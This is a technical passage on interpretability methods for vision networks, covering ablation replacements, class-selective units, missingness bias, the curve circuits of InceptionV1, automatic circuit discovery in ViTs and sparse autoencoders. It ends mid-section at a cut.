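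Li and Janson compared replacements in GPT-2-small, a language model, on sentences it had to complete with a person's name. The last column shows the result for the median part of the model.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% |
| Mean | The part's average activation | 33.0% |
| Resampled | The part's activation on another input, drawn at random | 17.7% |

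By this estimate, about 89 per cent of the damage from zeroing a typical part came from the inserted zero rather than the lost information. The proportions may be quite different in a vision network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that replacing channels with their means did more damage than setting them to zero in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. The opposite was true in GPT-2-small. The ReLU may explain this difference. It often sets a CNN's activations to zero, so later layers have received that value many times, but they may never have received a channel with its average at every position.

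The optimal constant can also mislead if the set of images is too narrow. On a set that contains only dogs, the best constant for a dog detector is its usual value on dogs. The network then labels the dogs as before, so the detector seems to do nothing. Replacing the detector's output with its mean over the same images has a similar effect. If the set also includes cats, no single constant works for both. Any figure for a part's importance should therefore be reported with both the replacement and the images used.

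### Redundancy and compensation

Suppose two units each detect a dog's snout and a later unit takes the larger of their activations, y = max(a, b), with a = b = 1. Setting either a or b to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces y to 0. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time will score both as unimportant, although together they account for the whole output. The opposite error occurs if the later unit takes the smaller activation, y = min(a, b). Removing either unit then reduces y to 0, so each gets credit for the entire output. Adding the importance scores of single units therefore doesn't reliably give the effect of removing them together.

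In compensation, a later part of the network becomes more active because an earlier part has been removed, whereas b in the first example is 1 whether or not a is present. Suppose instead that b = ReLU(1 − a) and y = a + b. On an image where a is 1, b is 0 and y is 1. If an experimenter sets a to 0, b rises to 1 and y stays at 1. The intact network's whole output on this image came from a, but a's importance as measured by ablation is zero. Recording activations on this image would not have identified b as the backup, because b was 0. The experimenter can reveal a's contribution by setting a to 0 while holding b at its original value of 0, which brings y down to 0. Circuit tracing uses interventions of this kind on individual connections.

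Training can also shift a network's dependence on individual channels from one layer to another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, trained an AlexNet while switching off a random half of the channels in its last convolutional layer at each step. In the finished network, removing one channel from that layer harmed accuracy on any class much less than it did in an ordinary AlexNet, but removing one from the layer before harmed it more. The two networks' overall accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

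Ordinary networks are highly redundant. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports that experimenters have removed more than 85 per cent of a network's parameters with minimal loss of performance. The amount of redundancy varies between networks. Morcos and colleagues found that, as more units were removed, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. They also trained 192 CNNs on CIFAR-10 with various settings and found that a network's tolerance of removals correlated at 0.914 with its accuracy on new images. Using ablation in this way does not require knowing what any unit does.

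### The dispute over selective units

Units that respond to one class and little else are the easiest to describe, but researchers have disagreed about whether they matter more to a network than other units. Morcos and colleagues defined a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

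Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and measured its importance by the increase in error over all the test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity for classes was almost unrelated to its importance, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying networks through their highly selective units may mislead. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for simpler features.

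*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation harmed the network more than removing less selective units.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the ablations but measured the loss of accuracy in each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer never lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point, but for more than half the units it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

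The two measures can rank units in opposite orders. For example, in a network with 100 classes, removing one unit might lower accuracy by 30 points on a single class and leave the others unchanged, which reduces overall accuracy by 0.3 points. Removing another might lower accuracy by 1 point on every class, which reduces overall accuracy by 1 point. The first unit is more important by Zhou and colleagues' measure, and the second by Morcos and colleagues'. In their own networks, Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that selectivity was a poor guide to the loss of overall accuracy.

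Whichever unit is removed, accuracy on at least one of the 365 classes will probably fall by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and removed random directions instead of units. The accuracy drop in the worst-affected class was then smaller. They also removed several units at once, choosing at each step the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on a given class most. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference.

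If a unit's label describes its role, the label should help predict which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fitting a predictor to the units of three AlexNets and applying it to two others trained from different seeds. The predictor used how well each unit matched various visual concepts, and it identified the right class for 38.7 per cent of units. Guessing uniformly among the 365 classes would be right 0.3 per cent of the time, so the concept matches are informative, though the prediction was wrong for most units.

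Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, replied that a unit's selectivity was only weakly related even to the largest loss its removal caused in any one class, with a correlation of about 0.22 in absolute value. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. Neither side disputes the other's measurements, and the weak correlation is compatible with a few selective units being very important.

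*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also examines classes individually, in a VGG-16 (another CNN) trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. The four units whose individual removal most damaged the network's recognition of "ski resort" all detect things typical of ski resorts. For every class, the study compares removing the 20 most important units in a layer with keeping only those 20. The second test is useful because if other units can act as backups, removing the 20 may do little harm, but keeping only the 20 would still show whether they are enough to recognize the class.

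### Training networks with less selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a unit that was present throughout training. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing what the network was trained to minimise:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. At each setting, 20 networks were trained from different seeds. For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and below 0.10 it fell increasingly. For a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity 2.5-fold did not lower accuracy, and reducing it 20-fold lowered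 accuracy by about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested.

The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the selectivity of this sum also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not just moved into combinations. In the last two it hardly changed, so highly selective combinations were still available close to the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

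These results show that CNNs can classify images well with units that are much less selective. An ordinary CNN may still depend on the selective units it has, because the rest of the network was trained with them. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, for example, classifies less accurately without its bed unit.

Selective units may also matter early in training but not later. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity in early and middle layers rises sharply during the first few passes through the training images, then drops. Removing selective units from those layers does much more harm during that period than later. In the paper's interpretation, the selective units left in these layers at the end of training are remnants of this phase. This would fit Morcos and colleagues' finding that selective channels in the early layers of a trained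 CNN matter little. However, Leavitt and Morcos' networks learned well under a penalty on selectivity, so networks can reach the same accuracy in other ways, even if selective units help in ordinary training.

### Removing parts of the image

Researchers can also remove part of the input, for example by covering a dog's snout to see whether the label changes. A CNN needs a complete grid of pixels, so they have to fill the gap, usually with black. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that a network may respond to the filling. When they blacked out random 16-by-16-pixel patches covering half of each ImageNet photograph, a ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph dotted with black squares slightly resembles. They call this distortion, the image-level equivalent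 of spoofing, missingness bias.

The labels also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the ResNet-50's new labels were unrelated to the picture. If an experimenter covered a dog's snout and the label changed, that would not show that the snout mattered, because covering a piece of lawn might also have changed the label.

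A ViT allows a cleaner test because it processes the image as a set of patch vectors, so Jain and colleagues could leave out the vectors for the removed patches. Their ViT often kept its original label even without large parts of the image, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. A ResNet-50 also became much more stable after training on images with half the patches blacked out. But retraining produces a different network, which may rely on different parts of the image than the original network did.

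Missingness bias affects explanation methods that depend on covering parts of an image. LIME, for instance, covers many sets of patches and uses the network's outputs to score how much each patch matters. Jain and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-50 with eight filling colours, and the top-ranked patches for different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen patches would. The ViT's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were left out instead of being filled with a colour.

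They then tested the explanations by removing the highest-ranked patches, which ought to change the predicted label sooner than removing random ones. The ResNet-50's labels changed at about the same rate whether the ranking came from that network, a ResNet-50 trained with another seed, or a ViT, or was random. The bias had made the test useless for telling a good explanation from a random one. The ViT's labels changed fastest with its own ranking, followed by the ranking from a ViT trained with another seed.

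Leaving out patches requires access to the network's internals. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct only the outputs. One of their examples is a ViT that identified a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. ViTs are evidently not immune when the patches are blacked out and not left out. To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the network chooses each class before and after blacking out:

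bias = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of intact images that the network assigns to class k, and qₖ is the share after blacking out. If a network classifies half the intact scans as healthy and 90 per cent of the blacked-out ones as healthy, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is 0 if the shares stay the same.

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and passes its class scores z through one extra linear layer, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected answer for a blacked-out image matches the network's original answer for the intact one. Across medical images, text and tables of patient data, this reduced missingness bias and often worked as well as or better than retraining the network. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial fault of the output.

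However, the measure is easy to satisfy, since a network that guessed at random but in the right proportions would have a bias of 0. Sridhar and colleagues partly answer this by showing that accuracy on blacked-out inputs also improved. The training target is a more serious problem for explanations. If the black patches cover the tumour, a faithful network should become less confident that there is one, but MCal is trained to restore the answer "tumour" whenever possible. The extra layer would also be harder to fit on ImageNet than on these medical tasks, because with 1,000 classes it has about a million weights. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a simpler layer when there are many classes.

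### Suppressing and driving face units

Ablation removes a signal, but researchers can also strengthen one and check whether the network's output then describes something that isn't in the input. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, did both with units that respond selectively to faces in Topo-Omni, a model that takes images, sound and text. They built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B by assigning its units to positions on a flat sheet and training neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring cells in the brain's cortex tend to. The face-selective units ended up clustered together in the vision part of the model, a ViT.

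For each category, they computed the direction that separates it from the rest, then added a multiple of it to the chosen units:

v = average activation on faces − average activation on all other categories

new activation = old activation + λv

A positive λ drives the units towards their response to faces, and a negative λ suppresses that response. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10 per cent of face-selective units, the model's accuracy at identifying faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the body, scene or object units reduced face identification only modestly. When the researchers drove 15 per cent of the face-selective units, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every stimulus. Driving the units for other categories had similar but much weaker effects.

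The comparison with other categories is a good control because it shows that disturbing units selective for those categories does not destroy face identification. But the disturbances may not have been equally strong. One measure of selectivity, d′, is the difference between average responses divided by their spread. It was 0.36 for the face units, 0.21 for the body and scene units and 0.14 for the object units. Since v is also a difference between average responses, the push on the face units may have been larger relative to their normal activity. Pushing random units by a matched amount would help to test this.

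Suppression here also differs from the ablations described earlier because the new activation still depends on the image. Suppose a unit averages 3 on faces and 1 on everything else, so v is 2. With λ = −1, its typical response to a face drops from 3 to 1, the value that later layers normally receive for a non-face. With λ = −2, it drops to −1, which could act as evidence against a face. The collapse in accuracy shows that face identification depends heavily on the activity of these units. Holding the same units at a constant would show how much of the collapse comes from lost information and how much from misleading activations.

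AlKhamissi and colleagues consider the experiment valuable partly because the selective units are clustered, so ablating them resembles stimulating or silencing one patch of brain. They also note that researchers can find and ablate selective units in models without this clustering. Clustering makes the target compact, but an ablation can show that a model depends on certain units even when they are scattered.

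### Necessity and function

AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the face units as both necessary and sufficient for face perception. The driving experiment supports a limited kind of sufficiency, since driving these units in an otherwise intact model is enough to produce the answer "face". It doesn't show that the units could identify faces without the rest of the vision network, or that a real face normally produces the answer by the same route.

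Calling a part "necessary" is harder to justify. If a trained network needs a part, every replacement that lacks the part's information should reduce performance, so showing that one replacement does is not enough. This is a good reason to use Li and Janson's optimal constant, the constant replacement that reduces performance least. Even a large drop in performance under that constant would apply only to the network as trained. If the network were trained a little further with the face units suppressed, other units might take over their function. Leavitt and Morcos similarly argue in a position paper that removing selective units from a trained network can't establish whether networks need to learn them.

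Showing what a unit detects requires different evidence from showing that a network depends on it. Setting the bed unit to zero showed that Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet depended on it to classify many photographs of bedrooms and youth hostels. But the unit might respond to something that usually comes with beds, such as pillows, just as the fur channel might have detected dog bodies.

Comparing the damage across classes can narrow down what a removed unit contributed. Removing a unit that seemed to respond to waterfalls reduced performance on waterfalls by 50 points but also reduced it on fountains and hot springs, so the unit probably contributes something more general than the class "waterfall". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on white backgrounds reduced performance most on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common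 except that they often carry lettering or logos.

Leavitt and Morcos, like Hu and colleagues, recommend predicting the effects of removing part of a network before removing it. If a unit's selectivity for curves matters, removing the unit should reduce accuracy on images that contain curved objects, and removing more selective units should reduce it more. If the network instead represents curves across many units, removing the corresponding direction should reduce accuracy more than removing any one unit.

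## Tracing circuits

Removing a part can show that a network depends on it, but doesn't show where the part's signal comes from or what later layers do with it. A claim about a circuit (a small set of connected parts said to carry out one behaviour) has to cover both. The curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 is the most thoroughly studied circuit in a vision network. Researchers traced it by hand, and more recent work automates the search for circuits in vision transformers.

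### Ten units that respond to curves

The curve detectors are ten units in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries within a range of orientations. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) set out to show that these units respond to curves rather than to something that accompanies them, and that colour and texture make little difference. They also aimed to show that the units have no important second function and together cover every orientation.

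Feature visualisation produced curves for all the units, even when the procedure rewarded variety among the images. A second, equally strong stimulus is therefore unlikely, but the method shows little about weaker responses, so Cammarata and colleagues studied one unit, 379, over its whole range on ImageNet. It was active in only 11 per cent of cases. Clean curves activated it most strongly, and curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle activated it weakly. Before the ReLU, straight lines tended to give values near zero, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees gave the most negative values.

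Many of the images that excite this unit most show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To rule this out, Cammarata and colleagues calculated the contribution of each activation in the previous layer by multiplying it by the weight connecting it to the unit. They then synthesised an image to match these contributions, and it showed curves rather than clock faces.

Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. When the unit responded strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve, but strong responses are rare. After weighting each level of activation by its size and frequency, the team found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total activity. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and their contribution pictures showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata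 had marked as unrelated. This explanation is plausible but partly circular, because it uses the unit's own inputs to correct the labels meant to test the unit, so 55 per cent is a safer figure for what the labelling alone shows.

In the first of two further experiments, the researchers rotated natural images. Each unit's response faded as its neighbour's grew, which suggests that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. In the second, the researchers drew curves so they could change orientation, radius, colour and filling separately. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and filling made little difference. They responded partially to corners when one arm lay along the preferred curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder, so a line at the right angle is not enough for a full response.

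In the drawings, barely perceptible changes in orientation or radius moved the activation by several standard deviations, so even a good description of the unit predicts its response to a particular curve only roughly. Some drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the ImageNet average, far outside the unit's normal range. The evidence from drawings is therefore strongest where results from photographs match it.

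### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

To learn how the network computes a curve, which none of these experiments shows, Olah and colleagues examined the weights between an earlier, cruder set of curve detectors and the ones in mixed3b. They found positive weights along an arc between detectors of the same orientation, and negative weights all along the arc between detectors of opposite orientations. When two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the two align better. The whole pattern rotates from one unit to the next. The mixed3b curve detectors in turn feed units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if they signal curves.

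This is much more specific than a correlation, since the weights could have had any pattern. But the diagrams merge two successive steps of the network into one and leave out a ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues also do not understand the role of many smaller weights, which may each matter little but could have a large combined effect.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group tested its understanding by building a replacement by hand. They set the weights of an empty network so that simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines and early curves combine into full curve detectors. Rohin Shah adds in his Alignment Newsletter summary that one author chose the weights without looking at the original ones, and that the network has around 50,000 weights. This is feasible because most of the units are rotated copies of one another. By Shah's estimate, this symmetry reduces the amount a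 person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

The hand-built units approximated the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. According to Shah, however, unlike the originals, they were not robust to colours and textures. Their success on drawn curves shows that the written-down algorithm does detect curves, which a diagram alone could not establish. InceptionV1 must also do something to handle colour and texture that the hand-built version leaves out, and some of the unexplained weights may be responsible.

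Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, goes further and concludes from the rebuilding that the explanation accurately reflects how the original circuit is organised. Similar responses to drawn curves can't establish this alone, because a differently wired network could also produce them. The evidence about organisation comes from the weights, and the rebuilding shows that the main pattern in them is enough to produce those responses. Rabiza also discusses a strict philosophical standard that requires an explanation of a mechanism to include every causally relevant part. The account of the curve circuit doesn't meet that standard, though it may still be right about the circuit's main pathway.

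### Curve detectors that single units did not reveal

The ten units leave gaps in the range of orientations, including two large ones. Cammarata and colleagues noted that "double curve" units, which respond to two quite different orientations, help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations with sparse autoencoders. On drawn curves, some of the autoencoder features closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations that no single unit covered but that the network encoded in combinations of units.

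Gorton also examined one of the double curve units. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each of the two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third feature was an artifact of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. The double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened. This fits the idea that the unit combines two separate features, but it also means the split depends on the penalty the experimenter chooses.

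Gorton presents these results as examples, without systematically testing how typical they are. They also cover only one branch of mixed3b, a subset of its channels that share a filter size. In later autoencoders trained on the whole layer, even the features most concentrated in that branch had only about 80 per cent of their positive weight there, so the first analysis must have missed some of the layer's features. None of this undermines the evidence about the original ten units, but a circuit diagram with ten curve detectors was incomplete.

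Even the longer list may divide the network in the wrong places. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a group that includes Cammarata, argue that the units and the autoencoder features are all fragments of one continuous structure. Their method groups directions into blocks. A block as a whole is either active or inactive, but its activity can lie anywhere in the space that its directions span. A single block with 16 dimensions stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve turns through an angle θ, the block's contribution m traces a closed loop, which they broke down into waves:

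m(θ) = Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

The vectors a_ω and b_ω give the size and direction of each wave, and ω is how many times it repeats in a full turn. The first three waves account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. The wave with ω = 2 has the same value when a curve is turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this wave to explain an earlier observation that some families of curve units repeat after half a turn.

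The argument that the large number of curve features in a sparse autoencoder is an artefact of the method is convincing, because a method that assigns one direction to each feature has to split the loop that activations trace as a curve rotates into separate features. It is less clear whether the network itself treats orientation as one continuous quantity, since ten units that respond to overlapping ranges of orientation would also produce a loop. An experimenter could try to distinguish the two possibilities by moving the activation to a point on the loop between two units' preferred orientations and checking whether later layers respond as they do to a real curve at that angle.

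Something like the curve circuit may also exist in ViTs. Kim and colleagues found a progression from colour contrast to lines to curves, although they traced it in a simplified replacement for the network.

### Automatic circuit discovery in a ViT

The work on ten curve units took months. Researchers who draw circuits by hand must also decide which connections to include. In Olah and colleagues' circuit, for example, a car detector combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) addresses what justifies such a choice, and how much of the original unit's behaviour would survive if the other connections were removed.

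Activation patching is one way to answer both questions. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) applies it to the connections of a ViT with a method called Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery). Vi-CD finds the circuit for a class such as "zebra" as follows.

1. Represent the network as a graph. Its parts are the MLPs and the attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run side by side within a block. Every part adds its output to the residual stream and so has a connection to each part that comes after it. To keep the graph manageable, Vi-CD gives all the heads in a block one shared input. With 12 blocks of 12 heads, this leaves about 2,000 connections.
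2. Collect 128 zebra photographs that the network labels correctly. For each one, use a version in which software has cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background (inpainting).
3. Run the network on both versions and record what every part contributes to the residual stream.
4. Take one connection at a time and replace the signal it carries with the signal from the inpainted version. If the zebra score hardly changes, leave the replacement in place. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, restore the original signal and keep the connection in the circuit.
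5. Measure how often the network still answers "zebra" when only the circuit's connections carry signals from the original photographs.

In symbols, the input to a part v during patching is

input to v = Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ rᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) r̃ᵤ]

where rᵤ is the contribution of an earlier part u for the original photograph and r̃ᵤ is its contribution for the inpainted one. The switch iᵤᵥ is 1 if the connection from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. If u contributes 4 with the zebra and 1 without it, cutting the connection changes the signal from 4 to 1, not to 0. This should cause less of the disruption that arbitrary replacement values produce in ablations. It also allows u's signal to reach one later part and not another, whereas removing u would affect them all.

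The last step measures faithfulness. Żukowska and colleagues count a circuit as faithful if

accuracy of the full network − accuracy of the circuit ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the circuits reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections, or roughly 200. The strongest competing method, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, needed about ten times as many for comparable accuracy. Vi-CD also found small, accurate circuits in OpenCLIP, a ViT trained on images with captions.

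Żukowska and colleagues chose the threshold for each class so that the circuit would keep more than 80 per cent of the network's performance. The accuracy figures partly reflect this choice, so the informative result is how few connections were enough to keep that performance.

To see how repeatable the circuits were, they ran the search 20 times per class with different samples of photographs. They compared two circuits A and B by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one:

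J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The values were between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits of 200 connections each would share between 150 and 178. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable, and larger samples of photographs made the circuits more alike. Circuits for related classes also overlapped more than those for unrelated ones. For instance, the Pembroke corgi circuit had much more in common with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the variation between runs reflects real redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to support the same behaviour.

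### Misleading text in images

Words in an image can mislead OpenCLIP. If someone writes "espresso" on a photograph of something else, the model often labels it "espresso". Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuits behind this error by swapping the roles of the images, using the photograph with the word as the original and the same photograph without it as the altered version.

They then tried to turn the error off. For each part of the circuit, they computed the average difference v between its normalised output with the text and without it. While the model was running, they subtracted a multiple of v from the output h wherever h pointed partly in the direction of v:

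new h = h − α · max(c, 0) · v

Here c measures how much of v is present in h, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The table gives percentages before and after the intervention, averaged over 13 words that were effective as attacks, with α set so that attacks succeeded about 90 per cent less often.

| Text added | Attacks that succeed | Accuracy on photographs with text | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
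|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

Applying the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen connections reduced accuracy about as much but prevented far fewer attacks. Applying it to connections outside the circuit hardly reduced attacks until the model's performance had deteriorated badly. These controls are good evidence that the circuits contain parts that carry the text's influence.

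The intervention results are weaker evidence for the connections between parts of the model. The intervention changes a part's output, so it tests whether Vi-CD picked the right senders more than whether it picked the right connections. The controls matter because disturbing a model at random can have some of the desired effect. In a second test, the model could wrongly match harmless images to captions with weapon words inserted. Suppressing the weapon circuits reduced the error rate from 11.7 to about 5 per cent, but suppressing random connections reduced it to about 9. About two-fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

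### From a circuit to an algorithm

A list of connections doesn't specify what information passes along them. *Causal scrubbing*, which proposes a way to test hypotheses about networks, makes the same point about earlier methods that identify important components. To say that a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers have to specify what each stage represents and then change that content.

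In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied ViTs trained to judge whether two objects in an image are the same. They propose that the networks often first build a description of each object, with shape and colour stored in separate groups of directions, and then compare the two descriptions. Attention patterns fit this account, since early layers mostly relate patches within one object and later layers relate patches across the two.

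The interventions provide stronger evidence. Suppose an image shows a red square and a blue square, and the network answers "different". If the account is right, replacing only the colour information in the network's representation of the blue square with that of a red object should change the answer to "same". Lepori and colleagues found that such edits could change the answer as predicted. To test the comparison stage, they used a harder task, in which the network judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Changing a direction that encodes "same" or "different" for one pair could reverse the final answer.

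These experiments test a stated algorithm by checking whether each edit produces the answer the algorithm predicts. But the method for finding the colour and shape directions is trained to produce the expected changes, so it could find directions that can change the answer but that the network doesn't normally use for colour or shape. An edit is therefore more convincing if it also works for objects left out of that training.

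### Does preserved accuracy reveal how the network works?

Vi-CD shows that a small set of connections is enough to preserve accuracy under certain conditions. This doesn't establish that the network uses these connections to recognise zebras.

A sufficient circuit may not be necessary. If a ViT can recognise zebras by either their stripes or their outline, each route can back up the other, so the search will discard whichever it tests first and keep the other. The remaining circuit would fully preserve accuracy but give a misleading account of a network that uses both routes. An experimenter could expose this problem by reversing the experiment, sending the inpainted signal through the circuit and the original signal through the rest of the network. If the network still classified the image as a zebra, the circuit was not necessary. The experiments on misleading text come closer to showing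 necessity, since interfering with the circuit's parts stopped most attacks.

The circuit also depends on the altered image. The connections outside it still carry signals, including everything the inpainted photograph has in common with the original. If a network recognised zebras partly by the savannah, the search would discard the connections that carry the savannah, because it appears in both versions. Żukowska and colleagues want this, because they are looking for the pathways that process the object. But the claim that 10 per cent of the connections are enough holds only while the other 90 per cent supply the background. Replacing the zebra with a horse should instead pick out whatever separates zebras from horses, and might discard connections needed to recognise both animals.

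Accuracy is a loose measure of whether two computations agree. The definition of faithfulness sets no limit on how much better a circuit may do than the full network, and pruned circuits sometimes do much better. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* measures how well a circuit can stand in for the output unit of a category. The median circuit needed only 5 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score, and it peaked at 188 per cent with about 13 per cent of the connections. The proposed explanation is that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and pruning removes the competition. If so, a circuit can score well because it leaves out part of what the network does.

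Testing a class circuit only on images of its own class has another flaw, because a circuit that output "zebra" for every image would get a perfect score. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and showing that the merged circuit can distinguish them. A stricter test would compare the circuit's scores for all 1,000 classes with the full network's on each image, including images the network misclassifies.

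The class circuits don't currently cover such errors, because the search uses only photographs that the network labels correctly. Żukowska and colleagues list thresholds for 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, nine of them dog breeds. The curve circuit is narrower still. It explains in detail one family of features in the early layers of one CNN, InceptionV1, but not how that network labels any photograph.

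## Whether a second analysis would find the same features and circuits

Repeating a circuit search with different photographs can give a different result. Vi-CD's circuits for the same class, for example, shared only part of their connections when the photographs changed. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer can also find different features, because their training starts from random numbers. A statement such as "this layer has a feature for rabbit ears" may therefore describe one training run of the autoencoder rather than the network.

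### How a sparse autoencoder divides up a layer

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, such as the vector for one patch in a ViT, and approximates it as a weighted sum of learned directions:

zₖ = max(0, wₖ · (x − b) + βₖ)

x̂ = b + Σₖ zₖdₖ

Here dₖ is the direction of feature k, with length 1, and zₖ is its coefficient, which sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. The weights wₖ and the constant βₖ determine which vectors make the feature active, and b is a common offset. The full set of directions is the dictionary. For a layer whose vectors have 768 numbers, it might contain 6,144 directions. Training adjusts all these values to minimise

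loss = ‖x − x̂‖² / n + λ Σₖ zₖ

where n is the length of x. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each vector.

This loss rewards a dictionary only for being accurate and sparse, regardless of what the network's later layers do with x, and several dictionaries may do equally well. Suppose a layer encodes the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle of radius 1, with all orientations equally common, and the autoencoder has four features. Directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can reconstruct every point exactly, and so can directions at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. A point at 45 degrees needs two coefficients of 0.71 in the first dictionary but only one coefficient of 1 in the second, and the reverse is true for a point at 0 degrees.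 Averaged over the circle, the two losses are identical, so the random initialization determines which dictionary training produces.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. With eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart, the coefficients for any point never need to add up to more than 1.08, compared with 1.41 for four directions. If the autoencoder can learn to compute those coefficients, a larger dictionary lowers the penalty by using narrower features. Lin and Liu (2026) describe a real case in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions*. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same language model, and about a third of the features in a larger one were absent from a smaller one.

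### Comparing directions

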